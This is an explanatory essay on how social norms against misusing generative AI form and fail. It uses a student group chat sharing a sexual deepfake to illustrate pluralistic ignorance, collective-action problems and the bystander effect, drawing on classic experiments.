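# How social norms around misuse of generative AI form, spread and tip

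## What a social norm is and how it can fail

Social norms are a group's informal rules about which behaviour to approve of and which to condemn. Members hold one another to these rules without a court or a written code. Such norms are now forming around generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request. Students are settling among themselves how much help with an essay counts as cheating, and scientists, volunteer encyclopedia editors and political campaigners are settling similar questions about their own work. *Misuse* means a use of generative AI that harms or deceives others or breaks the rules of the setting. People readily agree that some uses are misuse but disagree about others.

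Pressure against misuse can come from peers or from officials. An *informal sanction* is a penalty that peers impose without official authority, such as reproach, mockery, exclusion or loss of reputation. *Formal governance* consists of written rules with an appointed enforcer, such as laws, the rules of a university or conference, or a platform's terms. According to Cristina Bicchieri's *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), a law specifies whom it binds, what they must do and what happens if they don't, whereas a social norm is usually unspoken and has no known starting date. People who break a norm face informal penalties, and people who comply earn informal rewards such as praise and status.

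Informal sanction costs little, and some legal scholars have recommended it over law partly for that reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). But according to the same entry, nobody has a simple way to change a norm on purpose, whereas a legislature can amend a law. How far informal sanction can limit the misuse of generative AI, and when formal rules have to take over, depends on why people follow norms and why they stop.

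### What people think, and what they think others think

Twelve students on a university course share a group chat. One of them posts a sexual deepfake of a woman on the course, meaning a sexual image of a real person, made or altered with AI, that was created or shared without her consent. All the others see it, but nobody responds to it, and ten minutes later someone asks about Thursday's reading.

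Suppose nine of the eleven who saw the picture find it vile. That is their private view. Each also has a belief about what the others do, for instance that people in this chat share such pictures and don't object to them. Psychologists call this the *descriptive norm*. Each also has a belief about what the others approve or disapprove of, called the *injunctive norm*. A student can find the picture vile and still believe that most of the group shares such things and would laugh at anyone who complained.

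The two terms come from Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, who separated the "is" of a norm from its "ought" because the two can push people in opposite directions. In a hospital car park, they either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter, left a handbill on each windscreen, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. Hardly anyone approves of littering, so the injunctive norm was the same throughout. Even so, 41 per cent of visitors dropped the handbill when the floor was dirty and 11 per cent when it was clean. The gap widened, to 54 against 6 per cent, when an accomplice first dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, drawing attention to the state of the floor. In a second experiment, on a path in an amusement park, 18 per cent of people littered when the path was spotless and 10 per cent when a single handbill lay on it. That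 difference is too small to rule out chance, but it fits the idea that one violation in an otherwise clean place reminds people of the rule. If so, the first fake nude posted in a chat may affect its members differently from the twentieth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao that tested what happens when the two kinds of norm conflict. One player decided how to split a sum of money with another, who had no say. Some of the deciding players first learned what earlier players had done, some learned what earlier players said one ought to do, and some learned both. Each kind of information changed behaviour when given alone or when the two agreed. When one favoured generosity and the other selfishness, only the information about what people had done made a difference. Splitting a small sum in a laboratory is very different from humiliating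 a classmate, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a pinned message saying "no fake nudes" will have much effect in a chat full of them.

### Bicchieri's account: following a rule on conditions

These beliefs matter in Bicchieri's theory because a social norm exists in a group when enough members prefer to follow a rule on condition that they hold two expectations. The first is that a sufficiently large part of the group follows the rule, which she calls an *empirical expectation* and which corresponds closely to the descriptive norm. The second is that a sufficiently large part of the group thinks people ought to follow it and may penalise those who don't, which she calls a *normative expectation* and which is close to the injunctive norm. Someone who loses either expectation no longer prefers to follow the rule. How many people count as "sufficiently large" varies from person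 to person, so one student in the chat would speak up if she thought two others would back her, while another would want eight.

Bicchieri predicts that when someone's own opinion conflicts with their normative expectations, they will follow the expectations. She cites many psychological studies in which personal beliefs about right and wrong correlated poorly with behaviour. A norm can therefore collapse without anybody's values changing. In an example from the Stanford entry, a large band of thieves moves into an honest community. Residents stop expecting honesty from one another, and then see no reason to be honest themselves.

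Moral norms are different, she argues, because people follow them whatever others do. That everyone else does the same is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues, but not for committing an atrocity. The distinction matters in the chat, where a student may find *making* a sexual deepfake unthinkable, yet decide whether to *object* to one entirely by who else objects. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, doubt that wholly unconditional norms are common enough to matter much to social science. They point out that someone who declared a moral rule no one else endorsed would seem to have misunderstood what morality is. If they are right, even the prohibition on making a deepfake rests partly on what people expect of one another.

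### How a norm against misuse fails

The silence in the chat could have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

The students may have misread one another. Nine of them object, each sees that nobody else has said anything, and each concludes that the others don't mind. This is *pluralistic ignorance*, a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most others think or privately do. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, traces the idea to the social psychologist Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz. Katz found that most white members of college fraternities said they had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out, because they believed that most of their fellow members did object. (The standard modern demonstration concerns students and drinking.)

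People take everyone else's behaviour at face value even when they are hiding their own feelings. Miller offers two explanations. First, people overestimate how much of their discomfort shows, so a man who thinks he looks appalled compares himself with others who look calm. Second, they explain identical behaviour differently, attributing their own silence to embarrassment and other people's to a lack of concern. The second explanation probably matters more in a text chat, where nobody can see anybody's face. Large online groups add another source of error, because a small number of people with extreme views write much of what everyone reads, and readers mistake them for the majority.

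Something similar seems to occur with technology that troubles people privately. In *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance*, Rader (2023) gave 746 American adults a short story about a person like themselves whose phone could infer something about them, such as how often they sleep through an alarm or visit the toilet. The stories varied in whether most or few neighbours used their phones this way and whether most or few thought it acceptable. Both details affected how likely participants thought the person was to go along, although participants also reported concern about privacy. Rader considers the results consistent with pluralistic ignorance, but they are weaker evidence than a record of what people did because they concern an imaginary person's choices.

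A second possibility is that the students read one another correctly and still do nothing. Each may suppose that one of the other ten will say something, tell the woman in the picture or report the post to the university. This is known as the bystander effect, which researchers made famous by staging emergencies in front of unsuspecting witnesses. *Bystander non-intervention* is the failure of people who witness a wrong to object, help or report it. It overlaps with pluralistic ignorance, because other people's inaction can persuade a witness that nothing is wrong, but it can continue after that mistake is corrected.

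A minority may instead be moving the group. If three of the twelve post such pictures every week and never apologise, a few others may join in, and the rest may come to see it as what the chat is for. *Critical mass* is the share of a group that must commit to a new behaviour before most of the rest follow, and *tipping* is the rapid shift of the whole group once the committed share passes that level. Experimenters have produced such shifts in online groups that had already settled on a name for something. The mechanism doesn't favour bad behaviour, so three students who object every time might tip the chat the other way.

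### When nobody is mistaken

A norm can also fail when every member knows exactly what the others think. Suppose the same twelve students have an essay due, and the lecturer marks the essays against one another. Each student would get a better mark by having a chatbot write the essay, whether or not the others did. But if all twelve use one, the advantage cancels out and nobody learns anything. They would all prefer that nobody used one. This is a *collective-action problem*, in which each person gains by doing something that everyone would prefer nobody did. Researchers have measured something close to it among students.

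Pluralistic ignorance involves a false belief, which a survey showing that most students disapprove of chatbot-written essays would correct. A collective-action problem involves no such false belief, and learning that others are honest can make it worse. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of such problems. Each of two players ranks the outcomes in the same order: cheating while the other is honest, both being honest, both cheating, and being honest alone. Whatever the other player does, each player does better by cheating. A player who learns that her partner is always honest has more reason to cheat, since she can now be sure of the best outcome.

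In Bicchieri's analysis, a norm helps by changing how much each outcome is worth to the players. Once cheating an honest partner brings reproach or guilt, anyone who expects honesty in return does better by being honest. The game then has two stable outcomes, one where both players follow the norm and one where neither does.

Punishing violations is itself a collective-action problem, because the student who reproaches the poster in the chat risks a quarrel, while the others enjoy the improvement without that risk. The Stanford entry describes a simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in which members of a group could break a rule and could punish others for breaking it, at some loss to themselves. When they could punish only rule-breakers, the group settled into constant violation and no punishment. The rule held only when members also punished those who had failed to punish.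 Axelrod did not account for the effort of watching for both kinds of offender, which might lead people to stop watching once violations become rare. According to the same entry, sanctions generally work well in small groups whose members meet repeatedly, know who did what and can easily monitor one another. A course chat comes close to meeting these conditions, unlike a platform with millions of anonymous accounts.

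### Mistaken beliefs and hidden views

Pluralistic ignorance is easy to confuse with *preference falsification*, the economist Timur Kuran's term for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) defines the private preference as the one a person would express in a secret ballot. In its model, people get satisfaction both from the reputation a public position earns them and from the integrity of saying what they believe, and they hide their view when the reputation at stake outweighs the discomfort of pretending.

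Preference falsification is something a person does, while pluralistic ignorance is an error a group makes about itself, and either can exist without the other. A student who knows that eight others share her disgust may still hide it because she fears what the poster might do to her. Another student may wrongly believe that everybody else on the course uses a chatbot for essays, and say so freely. The two often reinforce each other because, as Miller observes, people who hide their opinions after misjudging the group add to the misleading evidence from which others judge it.

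Ross and Wang argue that theorists, including Bicchieri, have blurred this distinction, which affects how change happens. People who are merely wrong about what is common correct themselves gradually and unevenly, as accurate information reaches them. When people have been knowingly hiding their views, a signal that it is safe to speak can bring a sudden reversal. Kuran's examples are revolutions, such as Iran's. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah's position to be very secure, and sixteen months later he had fled.

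In *Living a Lie*, Duffy and Lafky (2018) had people play a laboratory game about hidden views for money. In one version, twelve players each take one of two public positions. A player earns 9 points multiplied by the share of the group taking the same position if that position matches the player's private preference, and 3 points multiplied by that share if it does not. If every student in the chat is publicly going along with the picture, an objector who speaks up alone earns 0.75 points (9 × 1/12), while one who stays quiet earns 3 (3 × 12/12). With three open objectors, each would still earn slightly more by going back to silence (2.5 points against 2.25). With four, each earns more by speaking (3 points against 2.25). These payoffs do not depend on how many people privately object, so nine objectors, or even twelve, can stay silent indefinitely if each expects the others to.

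When people played the game, a majority seldom kept acting against its own preference, but it did so when the rewards for conformity were high enough. Higher rewards also delayed the change and made it more abrupt. The experimenters assigned the players' preferences, so the study can show how the incentives work but not how strong they are in a real chat.

Bicchieri warns that even when members of a group learn what the others really think, they may doubt that the information is accurate or that the others will change what they do. An anonymous poll might show the twelve students that nine of them find the picture vile. A student who is afraid of the person who posted it would learn that others share her view, but she would still have to be the first to object. An anonymous way to report the post to someone who can have it taken down may help her more.

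## Princeton students and drinking: how a group misreads itself

The standard modern demonstration of pluralistic ignorance comes from Princeton University, where much of student social life centered on drinking. Most older undergraduates belonged to eating clubs, whose taprooms served free alcohol from Thursday to Saturday, according to *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999), a Princeton psychology thesis that recounts the research in detail. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller suspected that many students had private misgivings about the drinking but assumed everyone else was as comfortable with it as they seemed. They published four studies of the question in 1993.

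### Four studies on one campus

In the first study, Prentice and Miller asked students how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits of Princeton students, and then how comfortable the average Princeton undergraduate felt. Students rated themselves as less comfortable than they thought the average student was. Any one student may be right about that, but a representative sample cannot be right as a group, because the average of their own answers is the average student's comfort. They also thought that opinion on campus varied less than it did.

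The first study always asked the two questions in the same order, and "the average student" is vague. The second study asked about students' friends instead, and had half the students answer about themselves first and half about their friends first. There was still a gap between the two answers.

The third study followed second-year students from September to December. These students already knew the campus norms, but the researchers reasoned that they had not yet settled their own drinking habits. Over the semester, the men's attitudes moved towards the position they wrongly attributed to the average student, while the women's did not change.

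The fourth study was about a new ban on beer kegs. Students believed that the average student disliked the ban more than they did. Those who felt out of step were less willing to collect signatures or spend time on a protest, and less inclined to attend reunions or donate money later. These are correlations, so students who already felt detached from the university may have been quicker to think themselves unusual.

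In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) asked new Princeton students to rate, from 1 to 11, how comfortable they and the average student were with campus drinking. The gap was fairly small. Students' own comfort averaged 6.98, and their estimate for the average student averaged 7.76. Both figures are above the midpoint of 6, so these students were fairly comfortable with campus drinking but thought others were more so. An earlier survey by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz, which Schroeder and Prentice describe, found a wider gap with a different question. Almost two thirds of students chose a moderate statement as their own view, roughly that getting drunk now and then is fine if work doesn't suffer. Fewer than a fifth chose one of the two more permissive statements, yet over 60 per cent picked one of those two as the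 general attitude on campus.

The difference between men and women has only partly held up. In Schroeder and Prentice's study, the men again closed the gap over the year and the women again did not. This time, though, the men's estimate of the average student's comfort fell from 7.87 to 7.12, while their own comfort barely changed (7.15 to 7.05). Schroeder and Prentice suggest that first-year students were less sure of their estimates and so gave them up more easily, or that opinion on campus had actually shifted.

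### How the error renews itself

A first-year student at a party might see people drinking and laughing. She privately has doubts, perhaps because she spent last Sunday looking after a sick roommate. She knows she is holding a cup mainly to avoid standing out, but she supposes the others are holding theirs because they like drinking. She decides she is unusual, so she keeps the cup and laughs along. The next doubtful student then sees one more person who looks at ease.

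She goes wrong in explaining why the others drink, and Miller and Cathy McFarland tested this kind of mistake in experiments that Wardwell describes. They gave people an almost incomprehensible paper to read, supposedly for a later discussion, and told them to come and find the experimenter if they had serious trouble with it. Participants guessed that 37 per cent of others would ask for help, but none of them did. In a second experiment, people read the paper in groups of three to eight, and only some groups were allowed to ask for help. Again nobody asked. People who could ask rated their own understanding lower, relative to the rest of their group, than people who could not. They had a reason to read something into the others' silence, and each apparently took it for comprehension while knowing that their own silence came from embarrassment.

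A vocal few can mislead a group offline as well as online. Miller cites research on prisons in which guards and inmates each thought their own side was more hostile to the other than it really was, because hardliners on both sides tended to make themselves the spokesmen. People also overestimate how closely their group fits its reputation. Students at Vassar, a college with a liberal reputation, overestimated how liberal their fellow students were. By the same logic, members of an online forum devoted to AI image tools would probably overestimate how much the others will tolerate.

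### A model in which beliefs lag behind attitudes

Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, turned this kind of account into a mathematical model. Each member of a simulated population chooses an action *x*: 1 for publicly backing a new norm, −1 for backing the old one, and 0 for keeping quiet. Each also has a private attitude *y*, between −1 and 1, and a belief *ỹ* about the average attitude of everyone else, on the same scale. People choose the action with the highest utility:

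*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*

Here *b* is the benefit of the new norm, *c* is the cost of taking any public position, *k*₁ is the weight a person gives to acting on their own view, and *k*₂ is the weight they give to fitting in. Keeping quiet always scores 0.

Suppose the new norm in the student chat is objecting to sexual deepfakes. One student is moderately opposed to them (*y* = 0.5) but believes the group moderately accepts them (*ỹ* = −0.5). If *b* and *c* are both 0.2, *k*₁ is 0.3 and *k*₂ is 0.5, objecting scores 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, so she says nothing. If she learns that the group is evenly divided (*ỹ* = 0), objecting scores 0.15 and she speaks up. But if the cost of speaking, *c*, is 0.4, objecting scores −0.05 and she stays quiet even though she knows the group is evenly divided.

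After acting, people slightly revise their attitudes and their beliefs about others. Their attitudes move towards their own action and the average behaviour they can see. Their beliefs about others move towards their own attitude and that same visible average. The new norm's benefit also affects both. The visible average leaves out everyone who keeps quiet. If one student in the chat objects, three cheer and eight say nothing, and an objection counts as 1 and a cheer as −1, the visible average is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5, whatever the eight think.

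The model's main result is that a group can misjudge itself even when nobody lies or keeps quiet. When a new norm offers some benefit, private attitudes shift first. The few people who act on their new views hardly change the visible average, so the rest have little reason to revise their beliefs about one another. The gap between people's attitudes and what others believe those attitudes to be widens, peaks and then closes as more people switch. Miller reports a similar pattern among white Americans during the civil rights era, many of whom stopped supporting segregation but went along with it because they thought other whites still favoured it.

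Gavrilets and colleagues also varied how strictly a culture enforces its norms. In simulations of "loose" cultures, which tolerate deviance, the gap peaked early at a high level and then shrank. In "tight" cultures, which punish deviance, change was slower and the gap lasted longer. They conclude that advertising the benefits of the new norm and publishing accurate polls helps in loose cultures, while making it safer to speak up, through anonymity or legal protection, helps more in tight ones.

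The model is not based on data, and Gavrilets and colleagues used theory to choose how tightness affects each parameter. In the main version, everyone observes the same population-wide average. The model also deliberately leaves out algorithms that amplify some opinions and bury others, which matter a great deal on social media. Its populations eventually stop misjudging themselves, though a silent minority can remain where speaking out has serious downsides. Drinking at Princeton does not clearly follow this pattern. One reason may be that a new class arrives every September and has to learn the norm from what it can see. Another may be that people mainly see their own circle. When Gavrilets and colleagues arranged the model's population into networks, local errors persisted.

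### Telling students the truth

If a false belief sustains a norm, correcting the belief should weaken the norm. Schroeder and Prentice tested this with 452 first-year students at Princeton during their first week of classes. Students attended with the groups they lived in, watched a seven-minute video of campus drinking scenes and then had a twenty-minute discussion led by an older student. In the peer-oriented sessions, the older student described the earlier findings that students misjudged one another's comfort with drinking, and the group discussed how such mistakes arise and affect social life. In the individual-oriented sessions, the group discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol, as many existing programmes did.

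Four to six months later, 143 of the students answered questions about their drinking. Those from the peer-oriented sessions reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, and the others reported 5.05. The same share of each group, about a fifth, had not drunk at all that semester, so the difference came from how much the drinkers drank.

The result is striking for a single short discussion, but it is fragile. If the two kinds of session had worked equally well, chance would have produced a gap this large about one time in twenty. Even that may overstate the evidence, because Schroeder and Prentice assigned whole residential groups to a session but analysed the students as if they had been assigned individually, and people who live together influence one another's drinking. They also relied on students' own reports of their drinking, and had to stop collecting answers when the student newspaper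 ran an article about the project. University officials would not let them leave any students without a discussion, so the data cannot rule out that the individual-oriented sessions made students drink more.

By the follow-up, students in both groups had lowered their estimates of the average student's comfort with drinking by about the same amount, so that change does not explain the difference in drinking between the groups. Schroeder and Prentice propose that the peer-oriented session weakened the norm's influence without changing the norm itself. After the individual-oriented sessions, students who were very afraid of other people's disapproval drank more than average, however uncomfortable they were relative to their peers. After the peer-oriented sessions, fearful students who felt less comfortable than their peers drank less, as did less fearful students who felt that way. On this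 reading, the students learned that opinion on campus was divided, and people find it easier to depart from a norm once they know that others doubt it too. This result is also statistically borderline.

### From a discussion to a campaign

A more recent study found a similar misperception about support for diversity in the United States. In *Diversity and inclusion have greater support than most Americans think*, Isenberg and Brauer (2024) asked 1,001 adults whether they agreed with 15 pro-diversity statements, and what share of Americans would agree. On average, 82 per cent agreed, but participants guessed 55 per cent. The gap was 13 points instead of 27 in a later sample that used quotas for party affiliation, fewer statements and a finer answer scale.

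Isenberg and Brauer then corrected the error in two experiments with 723 white adults, one in states that voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and one in states that voted for Donald Trump. Participants played a game in which they had to spot the false statement among three. For one group, the true statements were poll results showing that most Americans support diversity. This group then scored higher on a set of measures that included valuing diversity at work and intending to confront discrimination. Most of the measures were self-reported and completed straight after the game, so the experiments show that a correction can immediately change what people say they will do. The Princeton students, by contrast, reported their behaviour months later.

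Universities have used the same idea in mass campaigns, with posters and advertisements giving the true figures for student drinking. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* reports research led by Perkins and Michael Haines on more than 75,000 students at 130 American colleges. Drinking on most campuses was well below what students supposed. Perkins and Haines advocate publicising the real averages. In a review of the field, *Social Norms and the Prevention of Alcohol Misuse in Collegiate Contexts* (2002), Perkins found substantial benefits in several pilot studies and campus experiments.

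Larger bodies of evidence give the idea less support. *Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students*, a Cochrane systematic review by David Foxcroft and colleagues (2015), covered about 70 randomised trials. Some effects were statistically significant, but the reviewers judged them too small to matter for policy or practice. The Cochrane result is a better guide to what an ordinary campaign will do than Perkins's favourable cases, which were mostly early projects. Enthusiasts tend to run such projects, and people are more likely to hear about the ones that succeed.

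In the Princeton sessions, students heard the figures alongside the people they lived with, and heard some of them admit to doubts. That gave the students a reason to expect support from particular people. A student who reads a percentage on a poster may think it has nothing to do with her friends.

### When the truth makes matters worse

Correcting people's beliefs about what others think can weaken a bad norm only if private opinion is against it. Where people overestimate the opposition to a behaviour, accurate information will encourage it. Gavrilets and colleagues cite surveys on affirmative action in which people underestimated support in countries where most favoured it and overestimated support in countries where most did not. Publishing the true figures where support was overestimated would show supporters that they had fewer allies than they thought. In one of Isenberg and Brauer's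 studies, Trump voters estimated the low support for diversity among other Trump voters fairly accurately, so a poll of that group would have had little error to correct.

Likewise, an anonymous poll in the student chat helps the objectors if nine of the eleven students who saw the deepfake find it vile, but if only three do, it shows those three that they are outnumbered and the poster that he is safe. Delay can also change the result. If the men in Prentice and Miller's third study are any guide, some people who disapprove at first will come to hold the view they wrongly attribute to everyone else. Schroeder and Prentice chose newly arrived students partly because the students' beliefs about the campus were not yet fixed.

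Figures about behaviour carry a further risk. Telling people that a bad practice is widespread, even to condemn it, gives them a descriptive norm to follow, as litter on a car park floor did for the hospital visitors studied by Cialdini and colleagues. A campaign that publishes the average number of drinks may restrain students who drink more than that, but it may also encourage those who drink less to drink more.

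Wesley Schultz and colleagues (2007) observed this with electricity use in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*. They told Californian households how their consumption compared with the neighbourhood average. Heavy users cut back, but households that had been using less than average began to use more. When the researchers added an approving hand-drawn smiling face to the notes for low users, the increase disappeared. Similarly, a university that announces that a third of its students have handed in chatbot-written essays risks encouraging the other two thirds to do the same. It would do better to publish the share of students who disapprove, if that share is high.

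## The seizure and smoke experiments: why witnesses do nothing

Even when everyone in a group disapproves of something and knows that the others do too, somebody still has to act. Research on why witnesses leave this to one another began after a man stabbed a young woman, Kitty Genovese, to death in a residential part of New York in 1964. The *New York Times* reported that at least 38 neighbours had watched without helping or calling the police. The story led the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to suspect that the presence of other witnesses, more than callousness, keeps people from helping. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) later found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses.

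### A seizure over the intercom

For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané invited New York University students to discuss the problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom, supposedly to spare everyone embarrassment. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter promised not to listen. The other voices were recordings. The first speaker mentioned, with some difficulty, that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and said he was going to die. About two minutes into that turn, the line went dead.

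The students in the main comparison were women. Each believed that she was the only witness, one of two or one of five, and could not find out what the others were doing. An assistant was at the end of the corridor. Darley and Latané timed how long each student took to leave her room and stopped the experiment after six minutes.

| Witnesses, as the student believed | Reported before the line went dead | Average time to report | Chance that at least one witness reports in time |
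|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column gives the man's chance of getting help from at least one witness. It uses Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*, where *P* is the share of students who reported and *n* is the number of witnesses. By the time the line went dead, his chance was about the same however many people had heard him, but the larger group was slower. After 45 seconds, a lone witness would have helped him about half the time, and a group of five would not have helped him at all.

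Every student who thought she was the only witness eventually reported the seizure, whereas 38 per cent of those who believed four others had heard it never did. Each of these two groups had only 13 students, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

Darley and Latané suggest that a lone witness carries all the responsibility for helping and would take all the blame for not helping. Five witnesses share both, and each can suppose that someone else has already gone for help. The two psychologists called this *diffusion of responsibility*. Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and sweating palms and asked whether the man was all right, so they were not indifferent. Tests of traits such as alienation and authoritarianism did not predict who would help. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other witnesses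 but unaffected by them. They were evidently wrong, so asking people why they stayed quiet is a poor way to detect the effect.

### A room filling with smoke

The seizure experiment kept witnesses apart, but in the smoke experiment Latané and Darley let them see one another. Participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, some alone and some with two other people, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico. After a few minutes, white smoke came through a vent and thickened until it filled the room.

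In Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), 75 per cent of participants who were alone reported the smoke. When a participant was with two accomplices who ignored it, only one in ten did. When three real participants were together, somebody reported it in three groups out of eight. If each of the three had been as likely to act as a person alone, somebody would have reported it in 98 per cent of groups.

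People who stayed in the room tended to explain the smoke as something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each saw two others who seemed unworried, and seemed unworried to them. This is pluralistic ignorance about a fact (whether there is a fire) rather than an opinion. It did far more to stop groups from responding than diffusion of responsibility had done in the seizure experiment, where the extra witnesses roughly made up for each one's reluctance.

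### Five steps to helping

EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* outlines Latané and Darley's account of helping as a sequence of steps. A witness who fails at any step won't help: they must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility, know how to help, and act.

The presence of other people can interfere with the first step, noticing. In the smoke experiment, 63 per cent of people who were alone noticed the smoke within five seconds, compared with 26 per cent of those who had company, probably because people avoid looking around a room full of strangers. In a busy group chat, a picture may scroll past before half the members have opened the app.

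At the second step witnesses misread the event, often because the other witnesses seem calm. After the seizure experiment, Darley and Latané gave 65 students a list of thoughts and asked which had crossed their minds. Twenty-six ticked that they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 ticked that they had thought it must be some sort of fake. A student who sees a sexual picture of a classmate could similarly mistake it for a joke that she is in on.

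Diffusion of responsibility affects the third step, taking responsibility. The fourth is knowing what to do, and 18 of the 65 students ticked a checklist item to say they hadn't known. What a witness needs to know depends on the kind of help. Darley and Latané distinguish direct intervention, such as breaking up a fight, which may take skill or strength, from reporting the problem to someone qualified to deal with it. Any student could report the seizure by finding the assistant in the corridor, and students were no slower to do so when they thought the other witness was a man who worked in an emergency ward.

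Someone who has passed all four may still be afraid to act. Darley and Latané thought their students were worried about overreacting and looking foolish, and about spoiling the experiment, but also about the guilt of leaving a man in distress. Those who did nothing seem to have gone back and forth between the two fears until time ran out. Nobody who waited more than three minutes after the seizure began reported it.

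Efforts to get more people to intervene have to address the step at which they are failing. A campaign about the harm of sexual deepfakes might help students who fail at the second step, but a student who is already appalled and doesn't know whom to tell needs a person to contact or a report button.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models diffusion of responsibility as a game. Suppose *n* people witness something, and each gains *b* if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*. A witness who acts therefore gets *b* − *c* whatever the others do, while one who waits gets *b* if somebody else acts and nothing if nobody does.

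When the twelve students had to decide whether to let a chatbot write their essays, each was better off using one whatever the others did. For a witness to an emergency, the better choice depends on what the others do. She would act if she knew that nobody else would, and she could safely wait if she knew that somebody else would, but she doesn't know what they will do.

If all the witnesses reason alike and cannot consult one another, the only stable outcome is for each to act with some probability *p* at which acting and waiting pay equally well. Otherwise everyone would switch to whichever paid more. The chance that none of the other *n* − 1 witnesses acts is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), so the condition is:

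*b* − *c* = *b*[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)]

This simplifies to (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, which gives the probability that any one witness acts:

*p* = 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

The probability that nobody acts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If the burden of acting is a quarter of the benefit, each of two witnesses acts 75 per cent of the time, and nobody acts about 6 per cent of the time. With ten witnesses, each acts about 14 per cent of the time, and nobody acts about 21 per cent of the time. That last figure rises towards 25 per cent as more witnesses are added, but never exceeds it. The size of the burden makes a bigger difference. If it falls to a twentieth of the benefit, perhaps because an anonymous report takes two taps, the chance that none of the ten acts drops below 4 per cent.

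Experiments support only part of this theory. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But groups with no volunteer became rarer as size increased, when the theory predicts they should become more common. Goeree and colleagues favour the explanation that people's choices vary somewhat at random. In a large group, even a small tendency to volunteer when the expected payoff favours holding back makes it likely that at least one person will.

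Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once for money. Everybody in a group received 10 euros if anyone volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others. In groups of three, somebody volunteered 67 per cent of the time at the lower cost and 41 per cent at the higher. All sixteen larger groups, of 15 to about 100 people, had at least one volunteer. At the lower cost, the theory predicts no volunteer in nearly half of the groups of 15. Raising the cost clearly reduced volunteering only in the groups of three.

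These results suggest that a large audience will usually contain somebody willing to pay a small amount to help. In the laboratory, though, volunteering cost only a few euros, and nobody could mock or threaten a volunteer afterwards. The game also assumes that each witness cares enough about the outcome for *b* to exceed *c*. A student who thinks the picture is funny gains nothing from its removal, so only the members who object count towards the size of the group. Finally, the game needs just one volunteer. One complaint may get a picture taken down, but one objection in a chat of twelve leaves much doubt about what the ten silent members think.

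### How far the effect holds

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. Overall, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when the perpetrator was present, when the risk of stepping in was physical and when the bystanders knew one another. One explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt, and are more strongly aroused by it. Another is that other bystanders can provide physical backup.

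In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, according to the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6 per cent of those sitting with someone else. When he was large, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

Evidence from real violence is even more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England, ranging from animated arguments to serious assaults. In 90.9 per cent of them, at least one bystander intervened, for example by gesturing for calm, pulling an aggressor away or comforting the victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10 per cent.

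Philpot and colleagues did not test whether individuals are less likely to help when others are present, and their results are consistent with that effect. On average, about 16 bystanders were at each conflict and fewer than four intervened, so most were not seen to help. The definition of intervention was broad, but the silent footage would have missed anyone who only shouted. The streets were full of bars and restaurants, where a conflict is loud, visible and hard to mistake for something else.

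When the harm is obvious, people may feel less responsible if others are present but remain almost as willing to help. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a Spanish study, asked about 1,550 people to imagine witnessing such violence, either alone or with others. Those who imagined others present rated their responsibility slightly lower, but their stated intentions to help the woman or call the police hardly differed.

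### Witnesses online

Most of the conditions that weaken the bystander effect are missing when people come across abuse on a screen. The witness is in no physical danger, and the perpetrator is somewhere else. The victim may also be absent, or not even know what has happened, so witnesses hear nothing like the choking over the intercom. Going by Fischer and colleagues' findings, other witnesses should discourage helping most in these situations. A group of friends or classmates has one advantage over a public platform, since its members are not strangers.

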